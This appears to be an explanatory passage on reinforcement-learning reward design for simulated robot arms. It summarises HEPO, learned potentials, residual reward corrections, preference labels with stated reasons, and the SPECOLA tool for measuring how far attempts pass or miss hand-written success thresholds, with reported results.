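If a designer can't tell which terms are extra, training can limit the damage they do. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, propose a method called HEPO, which trains two policies at once. One, π_H, learns only from the designer's terms. The other, π, learns from those terms and the task reward together, and must do at least as well at the task as π_H:

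maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

J is the return from the task reward, such as 1 for success, and H is the return from the designer's terms. To enforce the constraint, HEPO gives π this reward at each step:

(1 + α) × task reward + designer's terms.

The multiplier α rises when π does worse at the task than π_H and falls when π does better, but never drops below zero. This adjusts the weight on the task reward, so the designer doesn't have to find the right weight by trial and error. Suppose success earns 1 per step and a grasp earns 0.25. The task reward is multiplied by 1 + α, so a step of success is worth four steps of grasping when α is 0 and sixteen when α is 3.

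Lee, Hong and Agrawal tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the designer's terms alone scores 1. The averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Training method | Task performance |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Designer's terms alone | 0.98 |
| Task reward plus designer's terms, fixed weight | 0.84 |
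| Task reward alone | 0.17 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

HEPO has a modest advantage over the designer's terms, with a 62% chance of doing better on a given task. But experts had already put a lot of work into these rewards, which left less to correct.

The researchers therefore asked 12 graduate students with varying experience to write rewards, in a short time, for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The comparison could have been unfair if all the students had tuned their rewards for the same algorithm, so one group worked with HEPO and the other with PPO. On the final rewards, HEPO averaged 0.94 and PPO 0.44, where 1 is what PPO achieves with the expert reward. HEPO did better on nine of the 12 rewards. In one of those nine, the student gave the penalty on actions a weight of 1 instead of the expert's 7.5, and HEPO scored 1.68 compared with PPO's 0.30.

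On the other three rewards, both algorithms scored zero. Two of these rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The constraint can't help in such a case, because if π_H never succeeds, a π that never succeeds also satisfies the constraint.

HEPO's two policies share their attempts, so they need no more simulation than a single policy, but they use more memory. The method also needs a success signal during training and isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. For Sweep Into, it would require the arm to do at least as well as a second arm trained on the benchmark's reward. The grasping term may hold back that second arm, so meeting this requirement wouldn't prove that the term had stopped doing harm.

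### Turning the hints into a potential

Potential-based shaping scored 0.02 even though it provably preserves the best policy. Lee, Hong and Agrawal point out that this guarantee helps only with unlimited training data. They also used the designer's reward itself as the potential, and a formula written to give reward at every step may score states poorly, especially if it includes penalties for actions.

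Other researchers have had better results with potentials designed for the purpose. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports an average success rate of 85.0% on three real-robot tasks, which fell to 41.3% when the researchers removed the policy-preserving shaping from its learned reward.

Müller and Kudenko learned the potential from a vision-language model's comparisons of images. Their method collects labels much as Wang and colleagues did for Sweep Into and trains a model on them, but it turns the model's output into a potential instead of using it as the reward. The agent also receives a sparse reward of 1 for each step in which the object is in place. A wrong label can then slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

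This let them use small models that run on a single graphics card, even though some labels were close to guesswork. In Meta-World, the labels were correct 59% of the time for pressing a button, but only 48% for opening a drawer and 49% for opening a door. Always choosing the first image would have been correct 49.5% of the time. The model strongly tended to choose whichever image came second.

Even for the drawer and the door, average returns over five runs per method were slightly higher than with the sparse reward alone. By contrast, adding the learned reward directly to the sparse reward interfered with learning in three other tasks. In button pressing, the potential also led to the best policy faster than Meta-World's hand-written dense reward did.

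To test the method with worse labels, Müller and Kudenko had a program label images of the door task, with a chosen share of the labels wrong. When more than half were wrong, the arm tended to do worse early in training than it did with the sparse reward. It still learned the task eventually, even when every label was wrong.

Scoring above the sparse reward is a weak standard, though, because many runs with the sparse reward never reached the goal and scored zero throughout. The method also has to learn the potential during training, so it is usually slower than a good dense reward. If a random arm almost never succeeds and the labels are poor, the guarantee is of little use.

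### Learning a correction

A designer can also keep the existing reward and learn what to add to it. In the residual reward models that Cao and colleagues used on Sweep Into, the corrected reward is

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + c(s, a, r₀),

where r₀ is the original reward for action a in state s, and c is a neural network's correction. The original can be hand-written, written by a language model or learned from demonstrations. The method scales r₀ to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, keeps c between −1 and 1, and trains c on preference labels.

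Suppose r₀ is 1.5 higher for a gripped cube far from the hole than for a free cube near it, and an annotator prefers the free cube. The network can reverse the order by subtracting 1 from the gripped cube's reward and adding 1 to the free cube's. It couldn't reverse a gap of 2.5, so an extra term that dominates the original reward may survive the correction.

The method worked with some very bad original rewards. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a distance-based reward for pressing a button, an arm trained on that reward alone learned nothing useful, but one trained on the corrected version reached 100% success. The network had learned to associate a lower original reward with a better state. The method also did well when the original reward was random.

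The correction depends on the quality of its labels. When a program reversed 10% of the labels for the button task, ordinary preference learning succeeded 16% of the time and the corrected distance reward succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% reversed, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%. Most of the labels came from the benchmark's reward, and labels that consistently favour a grip would teach the network to add a grasping term even if the original reward had none.

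Using people's judgements could avoid this. Cao and colleagues ran a small test in which five volunteers made up to 400 comparisons between clips of an arm opening a window. The arm learned faster with the correction than from the comparisons alone. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward for reference, which may have influenced the volunteers.

A correction also needs testing on behaviour not used to train it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this by training a new policy from scratch on the repaired reward, for longer than the policies used during the repair were trained. The new policy may then find a loophole that the earlier ones missed.

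### Asking for the reason

Preference labels don't record why one clip is better, so a reward model can mistake colour for size, as in Hwang and colleagues' example of the red and blue boxes. To fix this, they add a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger".

A language model turns the reason into a vector, and a neural network turns each clip into a vector. The method splits the clip's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. For example, if the clip's vector is (3, 4) and the reason's is (1, 0), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Training then makes the part along the reason's vector account for the preference and discourages the other part from doing so.

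They tested this on a robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. When they swapped the colours, a reward model trained on this task and a similar one without reasons ranked 60% of the pairs correctly. A model trained with reasons ranked 82% correctly, and one trained with reasons for only a quarter of the labels ranked 78% correctly.

For Meta-World, a program generated the reasons for preferring one clip over another. It calculated how much each part of the benchmark's reward contributed to the preferred clip's higher score, and selected parts that contributed more with higher probability. For example, a reason could be that the arm "keeps a firm grasp while steering toward the goal". With such reasons, the model's accuracy on a new pick-and-place task rose from 55% to 66%. But in Sweep Into, the same program would often give the grip as the reason,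 which would reinforce the extra term.

A person would more likely say that the cube was closer to the hole. Such reasons could also help designers find extra terms. If annotators compare a hundred clips and never mention the grip, the designer has good grounds to test the reward without the grip term. Hwang and colleagues haven't tried this with real annotators, and they note that people's reasons can be unreliable and costly to collect.

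### The success test is hand-written too

HEPO and the method of Müller and Kudenko both reward success during training, and researchers judge nearly every correction by its success rate. But engineers also write the success test, and they usually choose its threshold by hand.

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that measures by how much an attempt passes or fails such a test. In one simulated task, a robot has to put a packet of chocolate pudding in a basket. Two attempts ended with the packet in almost the same place, just inside the basket. One passed by 0.056 millimetres and the other failed by 14.9 millimetres, a difference smaller than the width of the packet.

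Thresholds can also create differences between policies. In a task with two mugs and two plates, one policy succeeded in all 50 attempts and another in 45. All five failures missed the threshold by less than 4 millimetres, but both mugs were on their plates each time, so both policies followed the written instruction in every attempt.

The test can also be too lenient. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let a third policy continue for one second after each of its 47 successes on the mug task. The mugs stayed in place for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one of the other successes, the gripper was still holding a mug when the benchmark recorded the success, and then lifted it again. In another task, two policies turned on a stove and put a pot on it in 99 of 100 attempts, but in 89 of those successes the force on the robot exceeded 140 newtons, a limit the researchers took from a safety standard.

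If a designer deleted every extra term and rewarded only success, the robot would be trained to pass this test even where the test is wrong. For example, removing a grasping term from the mug task would not make the robot let go of the mug.

SPECOLA works with Meta-World, so an experimenter could record how far the cube was from the 5-centimetre threshold in each failed attempt at Sweep Into. Failures by a few millimetres would suggest that the threshold caused part of the gap between the text goal and the benchmark's labels. If the cube never left its starting position, the reward or the training would be a more likely cause.
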